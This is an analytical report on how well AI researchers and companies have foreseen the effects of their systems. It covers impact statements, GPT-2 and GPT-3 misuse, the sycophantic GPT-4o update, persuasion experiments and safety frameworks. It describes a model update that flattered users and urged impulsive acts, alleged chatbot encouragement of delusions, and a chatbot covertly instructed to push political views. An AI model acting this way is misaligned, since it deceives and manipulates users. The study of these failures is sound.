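Authors can still complete the checklist without naming a harm. The question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative potential effects on society. *RamanBench* (2026), a set of tests for software that identifies substances from the way they scatter laser light, answers "Yes" but adds that no specific negative effects could be identified. Yet police officers use handheld versions of this technology to identify drugs, so one foreseeable harm is that a good score on the tests leads a police force to trust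 a false reading and arrest an innocent person.

In *ImmuVis* (2026), about a model that analyses tissue images, the researchers also answer "Yes" and foresee no direct negative effects. But they write that the model might one day contribute to diagnosis and that its uncertainty estimates would act as a safeguard, which implies a possible harm, presumably a wrong diagnosis. Other papers say more. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, has a detailed impact statement in an appendix. These single examples don't show how common each kind of answer is.

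### What authors wrote

The 2020 statements are the best record of what machine-learning researchers expect from their work, because every accepted paper had to include one. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all 1,898 in *AI Ethics Statements*. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. In 185 cases (10%), the authors effectively declined to write one. This happened with a quarter of theory papers and 2% of application papers.

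The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing GPT-3's possible effects. Statements in papers on computer vision, the field that includes face recognition, averaged 166 words, slightly below the overall average.

Ashurst and colleagues also found that the average statement used synonyms for "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. The papers came from a narrow group of authors. Over 28% had at least one author from Google, Stanford, Microsoft, MIT or Berkeley, and only three had an author based in Africa. The authors may not think of effects on people in places where few of them live.

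To find out what the statements said, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random 300 of them and grouped the effects they found:

| Subject | Statements (of 300) |
|---|---|
| Efficiency, such as faster training | 90 |
| Bias and fairness | 72 |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 |
| Privacy | 58 |
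| Working on a wider range of problems | 46 |
| Accuracy | 38 |
| Being easier to interpret | 31 |
| The environment | 30 |
| Jobs and productivity | 19 |
| The media, including fake images and news | 18 |
| Giving more people access to the technology | 17 |

The statements most often discussed a property of the method. Many authors wrote that their technique was faster without saying who would gain or lose from that. Only 18 statements dealt with the media, the subject of most of Ho and colleagues' warnings.

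Nearly two-thirds of the statements (193) gave some indication of who might be affected, from "healthcare" in general to people who have lost the use of language. Only 31 mentioned timing, typically with no more detail than "immediate" or "long-term". Most of the NeurIPS predictions have neither a date nor a definite event, whereas even the vague forecasts in Culhane's audit of environmental impact statements concerned a particular dam or highway.

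The 2021 statements were supposed to focus on harm, yet 84 of the 231 that Liu and colleagues analysed discussed benefits, and some discussed only benefits. Thirty-three mentioned malicious users, and one mentioned biochemical weapons. Liu and colleagues noticed that the same few dangers kept recurring, mainly deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, although these differed widely in severity.

Authors seldom wrote about preventing the harms. Of the 231 statements, 26 proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only five described one that the authors had carried out. One of the five reported a faster calculation that reduced the energy the model used. The authors may have had technical reasons to devise it anyway, so it isn't clear that having to write a statement prompted them.

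The reviewers who checked papers for ethical problems were often more specific. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. One reviewer warned that software for changing one voice into another might help white supremacists harass people. Another pointed out that marketers and the police would be interested in a method for identifying individuals from their decisions. These warnings don't include a probability. Reviewers asked authors to add something in 64 of the reviews and to remove something in only six, so the usual result was a longer discussion of the same research.

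The comparison slightly favors the ethics reviewers, because they saw only papers that someone else had already flagged. The public reviews also leave out 215 rejected papers, some of which may have raised more serious problems.

### Why so little thought goes into them

In *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities about the unintended consequences of their work. All had built systems as part of their research, and nine had released one to the public. They considered the subject important but rarely thought about it. They had no established method for doing so, and they worked in a system that rewards quick progress and publication.

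Twenty interviews are too few to show how often researchers across the field think about the effects of their work. But Do and colleagues chose people whose work could lead to products for the general public, who have more reason than most to think about those effects. If they rarely do, theorists are unlikely to do so more often.

The NeurIPS rule gave authors little chance to find a harm early and design around it, which Gerrard considers the main benefit of environmental impact statements. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors wrote the statement near the end of their research, partly because the organisers announced the requirement when many projects were already well advanced. By then authors could choose only how to describe the work and whether to publish it.

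### Tools that suggest harms

Several groups have built aids to help authors and developers think of more possible effects. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a program for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. If a developer is writing instructions for a therapy chatbot, for example, the program displays a warning symbol, finds news reports of similar applications that went wrong, and asks a language model to suggest uses, people affected and possible harms. The developer can then edit these suggestions and add others.

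In a trial with 42 developers, those who had used the program were better afterwards at identifying harms on their own. This shows that the program widened the range of harms they considered, but the trial could not show whether the added harms were likely to happen or were false alarms.

Before building the program, Wang and colleagues asked ten Google employees to rate possible features out of five. Uses suggested by AI scored 4.1, reports of related incidents 3.3, and a feed of the latest incidents 2.4, the lowest score. The employees thus preferred imagined cases to real ones. Real incidents are the nearest thing to a base rate for harm, though a busy developer may well find an incident involving someone else's product irrelevant. Three of the four employees with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harm while writing instructions, but none of the six without it did.

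Other researchers ask the public about AI's possible effects. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), 156 people in the European Union each wrote a short fictional story about how AI that generates text and images might damage the news within five years. A third were ordinary residents, a third produced content for a living and a third were technology developers. Researchers sorted the effects in such stories into 50 types. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), the language model GPT-4 wrote stories based on the 50 types, and people rated 117 of the stories for severity, plausibility, magnitude and the danger to vulnerable groups.

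These exercises include people who are missing from the NeurIPS author lists. But a plausibility rating is a poor substitute for a probability, because added detail makes a story more convincing while making it less likely to match events exactly. Stories may be better evidence of what people care about. *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) used them this way, asking people to write about life with a personal chatbot and then explain why the effects in the story mattered to them.

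*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) sets out a format closer to a forecast. For each risk, the writer states who could be harmed, what kind of harm could occur and under what conditions. These answers would supply much of a forecast, though the format has no place for a date or a probability.

For its 2024 conference, NeurIPS also used a language-model assistant to review authors' checklist answers and suggest improvements that would help papers meet the conference's requirements (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant*, 2024). Such an assistant can point out missing or incomplete answers, but it does not test whether an answer's predictions are accurate.

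### Nobody has kept score

None of the studies of impact statements, or of the tools for suggesting harms, compares the predictions with what happened. Yet by December 2026 the 2020 statements were six years old, which is old enough to check many of them.

Authors' promises of benefits have similar weaknesses. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) criticizes machine-learning papers for supporting claims about social value with little more than benchmark scores, even in conference tracks devoted to applications. One exception is the conference on Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence, which for more than three decades has published papers about systems already in use, with measured benefits. Its authors can report outcomes because they write after the technology has reached its users, whereas NeurIPS authors usually write before then.

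### How to audit the 2020 statements

An outcome audit could start from the collection that Ashurst and colleagues made public, which includes each paper's subject area. It might run as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of 300 papers, and separately take the 100 whose methods other people have used most. The random sample shows how the typical author did. The other group matters because most papers have no visible effect on society, and a few have an enormous one. Report the two groups separately, so that the famous successes don't distort the picture.
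2. Keep the papers whose authors wrote "not applicable". That is also a prediction, and it can be wrong. A random 300 would include about 29 of them.
3. Have two people independently split each statement into single claims, setting aside those about technical performance alone. Fix the rules for vague words at this stage, before anyone looks at outcomes.
4. Choose a closing date, such as the end of 2025, five years after publication. Decide for each claim whether it concerns the paper's own method or the whole family of techniques.
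5. List the places to look for evidence in advance, such as court rulings, regulators' reports, company documents and collections of AI failures.
6. Give each claim one of four verdicts: happened, partly happened, no sign of it, or impossible to check.
7. Work backwards as well. Start from documented effects of AI, trace them to the techniques involved, and see whether the relevant papers mentioned them. This is the only way to count misses.
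8. Compare each statement with a borrowed one from another paper in the same subject area. The judges should not know which is which.

The borrowed statement provides the baseline that old forecasting exercises lacked. Suppose the auditors trace 60 documented effects to papers in the sample. If the papers' own statements mentioned 24 of them and the borrowed statements 21, the authors seem to have known little more about their own work than any colleague in the field did. If the borrowed statements mentioned only nine, the authors' closeness to the work helped them foresee its effects. A Brier score can't be used because the claims have no probabilities, but this comparison doesn't need them.

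The hardest part of auditing impact statements would be finding the outcomes. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed publicly reported incidents in which language-model applications misbehaved. It covers only these applications, so it could not be used to audit statements about image generators. It also looked at harm from the point of view of the company running the application, and found that the most common kind was damage to the company's reputation. A harm that embarrassed nobody important may never have reached the news, so finding no report of it would often mean that nobody had looked.

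Auditors would have to match effects rather than words. Misinformation was the most common hazard in the collection by Le Jeune and colleagues, where the term can mean a chatbot giving a customer false information, but in the 2020 statements it usually meant fake news.

Checking 300 statements would be manageable. They contain about 2,200 sentences. If half of those held a claim worth checking and each check took half an hour, one person would need about 14 weeks. Having a second person repeat every check would double the total working time. AI systems could do much of the reading, but today's models have learned what happened after 2020, so they can't substitute for a forecaster from that time.

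### From "could be misused for surveillance" to a forecast

The word "surveillance" appears 79 times in the 2020 impact statements. To turn "could be misused for surveillance" into a forecast, an author needs to specify an event, a date, a probability and a source for checking whether the event happened.

Imagine a paper on software that recognises the same person on different cameras from their clothes and way of walking. Its authors plan to publish at the end of 2026. They might write:

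| Part | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Event | A police force in the United States, Britain or the European Union routinely uses software that follows people from camera to camera and is built on this paper's method |
| Date | By 31 December 2031 |
| Probability | 8% if we release our code, 5% if we publish only the paper |
| Source | Purchasing records, police policy documents, court rulings and the software's own documentation; a named researcher at another university will decide in January 2032, and will answer "no" if there is no evidence |

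The probability should start from a base rate. The authors could look up 40 similar methods that other researchers published with their code several years earlier. If police forces had adopted two of them, the base rate would be 5%. The authors might raise that to 8% because their software works with cheap cameras, and lower it to 5% for the case in which they keep the code to themselves. (All these numbers are invented.)

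The three-percentage-point gap is the most useful part because it is the authors' estimate of how much releasing the code adds to the danger. A reviewer can weigh that against the value of letting other scientists check the work. Only one of the two probabilities can be scored, since the authors will either release the code or not.

One such forecast is little evidence of its author's forecasting skill. If the event doesn't happen, almost any low probability gets an excellent Brier score. But if 500 papers each included a forecast of about 8%, roughly 40 of the events should happen if the forecasts are well calibrated. If only four happened, the conference would learn that its authors' forecasts were much too high, and if 120 did, that they were much too low.

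The precise version also misses some surveillance, because the governments that watch their citizens most closely publish the least about it and the event covers only places where someone could find out. Authors might pick an easy event and leave out the worrying one. They could address both problems by keeping a sentence or two about the wider danger alongside the forecast, as long as nobody mistakes those sentences for a prediction.

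### Can theorists foresee anything?

Theorists have the strongest case against having to write impact statements. In 27 of the 300 statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, the authors indicated that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In 2021, authors made a similar claim in 18 of 231 statements.

*Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025) makes a careful version of the argument. The paper is about measuring uncertainty in gradient boosting, a widely used method for making predictions from tables of data. It answers "NA" to the checklist question on the grounds that there is no clear path to harms or benefits "tied exclusively" to its contribution. Hecht and colleagues' reply, that authors who promise benefits should also discuss harm, doesn't apply because the paper promises no social benefits.

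But hardly any harm comes from a single paper, so "exclusively" excludes almost everything. The sexual images that people made with adapted image models depended on several inventions, and each inventor could truthfully have said that the harm was not tied exclusively to their work. The objection is convincing about details, such as which website would host the models and in which year, but much less so about the general kind of harm, since Ho and colleagues knew they were building an image generator and that people already used such tools to make fakes.

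In another 30 of the 300 statements, authors mentioned that their work was theoretical but still described possible consequences. One group suggested that its results might help people design better tools against leaks of private information. Nobody knows whether these predictions were any better than making none. The audit could test this, though five years may be too short to judge theoretical work.

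Forecasting the effects of a whole subject area would be easier than forecasting those of a single theorem. NeurIPS sorted its 2020 papers into 162 subject areas. A conference could ask a small panel, including people from outside the field, to write a few dated numerical forecasts for each area and review them every few years. Authors would then only have to estimate how much their own paper changes those numbers. Many already reason this way. Liu and colleagues found authors arguing that their paper shares the known problems of its field and adds no new ones, often as a reason to leave those problems to others. With a forecast for the area, they would have to quantify that claim.

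## 2019–2026: AI companies predict how a released model will be used

A year before NeurIPS first asked for impact statements, OpenAI published a list of what people might do with one of its models, and withheld the full model because of the dangers on the list. It has since described several times how people used its products. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how customers use it, which researchers who publish a conference paper mostly can't. Readers can therefore compare OpenAI's forecasts with outcomes, but only roughly, because the company chose what to publish and seldom gave a forecast a date or a probability.

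### The misuse OpenAI feared from GPT-2

GPT-2, trained on 8 million web pages, wrote text by predicting one word after another. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI expected such systems to lead to writing assistants, better conversational programs, translation and better speech recognition. It also imagined people using them to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or fake posts for social media, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). It added "other applications we can't yet anticipate", which is too open-ended to be proved wrong.

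GPT-2's developers thought this kind of technology was making fake articles cheaper to produce, so they released only a small version of the model. They knew that other researchers could rebuild the full version, but hoped to gain some time for a public discussion. They called the decision an experiment and weren't sure it was right.

In May 2019 they adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions a few months apart while selected partners studied the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions:

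| Released | Parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.56 billion | 6.91 |

The model roughly doubled in size at each of the last two steps, but its credibility score rose by 0.65 and then by only 0.19. OpenAI gave the small final gain as a reason for releasing the full model. That makes sense if the danger is that readers will believe a fake, but it doesn't address the worry that the model lowers the cost of propaganda. A propagandist who can produce a thousand passable articles for nothing may not need them to be slightly better.

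Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, another OpenAI partner, adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists, showing that extremists could do the same. But by November 2019 OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. It admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, because OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

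In 2019, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI thought the staged release of GPT-2 and the partnerships were worth repeating. Later, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, it called its handling of GPT-2 an example of "outsized caution" and said that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from people's use of the current one. That may be good policy, but by then OpenAI also had a business that depended on releasing models.

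### What customers did with GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside developers use GPT-3, a much larger successor, through its own servers, which allowed it to watch for misuse. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3. Their purposes ranged much more widely than the political disinformation it had worried about most. Its rules and detection systems had at first concentrated on misleading political content and malicious software. It also found spam for dubious medical products and users who role-played racist fantasies, which had featured less in its risk assessments.

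The 2019 list included spam, but the developers misjudged how much of it they would see compared with propaganda. Because the list gave no probabilities, this error can't be detected from the list alone. It is less clear whether they foresaw the racist role-play. The list included abusive content meant for posting on social media, but people who role-play a fantasy may want it only for themselves.

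OpenAI also misjudged what form the propaganda would take. In earlier influence operations people had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. When it relaxed the limit for a few customers, it found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater danger.

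OpenAI failed to foresee even its own decision to release GPT-3 as a product. Its researchers first thought of the model as an internal research project, so they filtered offensive text out of the training data less aggressively than they might have. American agencies predicted their own actions more accurately than anything else in their environmental impact statements, but they had already decided to build the projects they described.

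OpenAI gave no counts in 2022, so nobody outside the company can tell how common each kind of misuse was. The cases it reported may also underrepresent covert government campaigns, because a government will take more trouble to hide than somebody selling diet pills.

### Nobody bet on a million users

In 2019, OpenAI listed "more capable dialogue agents" among the good uses it foresaw, but when its staff built one, they were unsure whether anyone would want it.

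According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a team began work on the chatbot in early 2022, partly because conversations would supply feedback for training. Early testers weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI turned to specialised chatbots for professionals, but lacked the right data to train them and went back to the general one. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told *Forbes* that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

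OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". Mark Chen, the company's research chief, recalled on an OpenAI podcast (2025) that staff were still debating the release the night before. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had asked the chatbot ten hard questions that night and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable.

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and Capital Brief reports that it later reached 100 million. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement, which is roughly the ratio of the highest guess to the five-day user count.

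OpenAI staff still expected interest in ChatGPT to fade after its launch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled on the company's podcast that he wondered on the first day whether the dashboard was broken, and on the third was sure the craze would die off. The host, Andrew Mayne, remembered Sam Altman making a similar prediction at the Christmas party.

The betting pool comes from a single employee's account, and people enjoy telling stories of unexpected success. But OpenAI's lack of preparation also suggests that it did not expect millions of users. The company ran out of specialised chips and database connections, and the service kept going down.

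Company leaders were slightly too optimistic in Todd's review of AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026, but here they were far too pessimistic. Todd mostly checked forecasts of what models could do and how much they would earn. In 2022 the staff already knew what the model could do, because another version had been available for months and the chatbot did no better on standard tests. They misjudged how much easier a chat window would make it to use. Chen attributes this to how quickly people who build a model get used to its abilities, which keeps them from seeing it as a newcomer would. If he is right, being close to the work made this forecast worse.

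Kahn reports that within a day of ChatGPT's release, people had asked it to fix computer code, write a cookie recipe, draft a *Seinfeld* script, answer medical questions and do homework. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that people had started asking it for deeply personal advice. The company said it had seen much less of this a year earlier and had not made it a main focus of its safety work.

### The flattering update

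By April 2025 about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, and expected the change to be fairly subtle. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please the user at the expense of honest or useful answers. In the last stage of training, a set of reward signals scores the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy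 in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the developers tested it alone.

Before the launch, OpenAI had run several kinds of check:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update |
| Safety tests, mostly for malicious use, but also for questions about suicide and health | The company released the update after running them |
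| Hands-on use by experienced staff | Some felt the behaviour was slightly "off", mainly in tone and style |
| A test for sycophancy | Did not exist |

The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users approved of and then tested whether users approved of it. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

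OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the checks before a launch. The developers therefore had to weigh good test results against a few colleagues' unease. They went with the test results, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

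The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to reverse, and this one took a few days to reverse. But a company can only reverse a decision quickly if somebody notices the problem, and Chen said on the podcast that only a small fraction of the heaviest users had flagged it.

OpenAI then made several changes:

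- Poor behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even if the numbers look good.
- Tests for sycophancy became part of the checks.
- Some updates will first go to users who volunteer to try them.
- The company will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI would have stopped this update if it had given more weight to testers' unease, but it hasn't published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Without that number, nobody can tell whether testers' unease is a good warning or often a false alarm, as many of Finley's tornado forecasts were.

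Some harms are also too rare for a small trial to reveal. Suppose, for illustration, that an update seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial of 10,000 people would have about a 90% chance of including no one who was harmed, but about 5,000 people would be harmed among 500 million users. The mistaken forecast of ChatGPT's popularity therefore mattered for safety too, because the number of people harmed depends on how many use it.

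### Attachment, and the lawsuits

In August 2025 OpenAI misjudged how users would react to losing a model. It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was better at coding and writing, and immediately cut off access to the older model. Platformer reported that this set off the largest user backlash in the company's history. OpenAI restored the old models within days. Some users had formed strong emotional attachments to them, and the company began to discuss such attachments publicly as a safety problem.

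Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy responded to a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

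These allegations concern ChatGPT in general, not only the update that OpenAI withdrew within days. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis without a chatbot, so the number of tragic cases alone can't show how many the product caused. But OpenAI can hardly say that the kind of harm alleged was unforeseeable, since it was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide and health before the April 2025 launch. The company was slower to foresee how many people would bring such problems to a chatbot.

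### Can AI persuade people on a large scale?

OpenAI's 2019 list of dangers was mostly about deceiving the public, and in 2022 the company was still giving particular attention to influence operations. Researchers could only guess whether AI could change many people's minds until they ran large experiments.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. These persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters had chosen the issues.

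| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21p, while a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had collected for the charity for years raised it by about 7p.

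The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

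Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the fear that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to push a political view. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly chose some of them to get a version that argued against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. For eight weeks, it did so whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

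The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, a change that could easily be due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader scale combining three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see at least one mention of basic income, because they had picked a subject that touches on jobs, money and AI. They had also replayed participants' earlier conversations to check how often the chatbot would raise it, a simple form of the statistical prediction of model behaviour that AI companies also use. After five weeks, only a third had seen a mention. The team then added an economics story to the daily news page and suggested topics on the home page, and the share rose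 to 60%.

Rarity explains only part of the weak effect. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met the intended argument by about 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on those who met it:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The effects are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary, and the open conversation's effect was 0.36. Even if everyone had encountered the argument, the covert effect would have been only about a fifth as large. The covert remarks were also shorter, totalling a median of 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Velez and colleagues measured the open effect within minutes, while the effects of many covert remarks had days or weeks to fade.

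The chatbot might have worked better if it had argued harder, but that would have been easier to notice. People in the covert group already rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. They used it as much as the other participants did during the study, but that means little because they were paid for at least ten conversations a week.

The experiment may understate how much a determined company could sway opinion, since the team changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. It may also overstate that influence, because few Americans have firm opinions about basic income. Velez and colleagues point out that even small effects could matter in a close election.

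The two studies suggest that those who gave early warnings were right about how persuasive AI text can be but paid too little attention to how seldom people read enough of it to be persuaded. Neither directly tests a fear on OpenAI's 2019 list, that fake posts and articles would flood the internet. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, but their experiments can't show how many votes or opinions those conversations have changed.

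### Fears that did not come true

The absence of serious misuse of GPT-2 by November 2019 might mean that the danger was small, or that the staged release held it off. A hypothetical set of 100 models, half dangerous and half harmless, shows how little the absence of misuse helps to distinguish these explanations. If developers release a dangerous model all at once, serious misuse comes to light within nine months in 60% of cases, compared with 20% if they release it in stages.

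In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 50 are dangerous and 50 are harmless. With staged release, ten of the dangerous models cause visible trouble within nine months and the other 90 models stay quiet. Of those 90, 40 are dangerous, so a quiet nine months should lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 50% to 44%. If the developers had released each model in full at once, only 20 dangerous models would have stayed quiet, and the chance would have fallen to 20 in 70, or 29%. A quiet period is therefore weaker evidence about how dangerous a model was to begin with when the precautions are more effective.

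A company can't take credit for its precautions just because little misuse followed, since a harmless model would have had the same result. OpenAI could have learned more from GPT-2 by saying in advance what evidence would change its mind. It came close in August 2019, when it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third version might alter its plan to release the fourth, but it didn't say how much misuse would be enough. Anyone could download the full model from November 2019, so OpenAI could have tested its forecast of misuse more fairly now that it was no longer withholding the model. But its 2022 review covered models on its own servers and gave no count of misuse for GPT-2.

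Experiments like the one on covert persuasion avoid part of this problem because researchers create the feared situation on a small scale. They can compare people exposed to it with people who weren't, but they can't show what would happen to a whole country.

The table sorts the main predictions by outcome, though some could go in more than one group. For example, OpenAI knew that models could flatter people, but it expected the April 2025 update to be subtle. The cases are also the famous ones, so counting the rows would not fairly show how often the companies predict correctly.

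| | Prediction or event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen and happened | Writing assistants and better conversational programs (2019) | ChatGPT, from 2022 |
| | Automated spam (2019) | Customers tried to use GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products |
| | AI that is good at changing people's minds | AI beat expert human persuaders in 2026, though most of the effect faded within months |
| Foreseen, but did not happen or has not yet | Misuse of GPT-2 (2019) | No strong evidence by November 2019, after a staged release |
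| | Long misleading articles as the main danger from GPT-3 | Limits on length made little difference |
| | Interest in ChatGPT dying down (2022) | It kept growing |
| | A chatbot quietly changing its users' politics | About 1 point in eight weeks, on one subject |
| Not foreseen | Racist role-play with GPT-3 | Common enough for OpenAI to change its safeguards |
| | A million ChatGPT users in five days | The highest staff bet was 100,000 in a week |
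| | Widespread use of ChatGPT for personal advice | OpenAI made it a larger part of its safety work in 2025 |
| | Flattery in the GPT-4o update | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
| | The backlash over the loss of GPT-4o | OpenAI restored access |

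## 2023–2026: testing and monitoring in place of long-range forecasts

In 2019 OpenAI listed the dangers it foresaw in other people's use of GPT-2. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have put more effort into a narrower task: measuring what a model can do now and deciding in advance which precautions to take for each result. Anthropic published rules of this kind, usually called a safety framework, in September 2023, and OpenAI did so that December. Companies report many of the results in a system card, which they publish with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

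Insiders are better placed to do this than to forecast effects on society, because testing a model that already exists takes little foresight.

### From a test to a safeguard

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, the company distinguishes two levels of dangerous ability:

| Level | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|
| High | Hold the model back until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk |
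| Critical | The same, and also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release |

In cybersecurity, a Critical model is one that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The first model that OpenAI placed at this level was Astra, and its case shows how the rules work:

1. On 18 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company announced early evidence that Astra might be Critical. It had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.
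2. OpenAI ran more tests. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it concluded that the model had reached the threshold.
3. The rating obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards, both against people who might use Astra for attacks and against misbehaviour by the model itself.
4. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards are enough. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

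OpenAI has since released Astra. No one had to predict who would attack whom, or in what year. The only dated forecast was the August warning, which covered the next two weeks and came true.

The rules still rely on other forecasts. Whoever sets a threshold is predicting that severe harm becomes likely at about that level of ability, and whoever approves the safeguards is predicting that they will hold. A test can show that a model lacks an ability only if the testers tried hard enough to bring it out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this full effort among the things companies say they intend, along with testing at set times during training and before and after release.

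The rules also apply only to the dangers on the company's list. The 2025 version covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and chose to deal with it in other ways. None of the remaining categories covered the flattering GPT-4o update, released the same month as that version. By August 2026 OpenAI considered the framework outdated and was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

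### A one-in-a-million failure

Suppose that a model gives a dangerous reply once in a million uses, and that its developers run 10,000 tests resembling ordinary use. If a failure happens at rate p, the chance of seeing at least one in n tests is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With these numbers, the developers have about a 1% chance of seeing a dangerous reply in testing. Ten million uses after release will produce about ten. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a widely used model handles billions of queries a day. At one billion a day, ten million uses take less than 15 minutes.

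| True rate of failure | Chance that 10,000 tests show it | Expected cases in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 100 |
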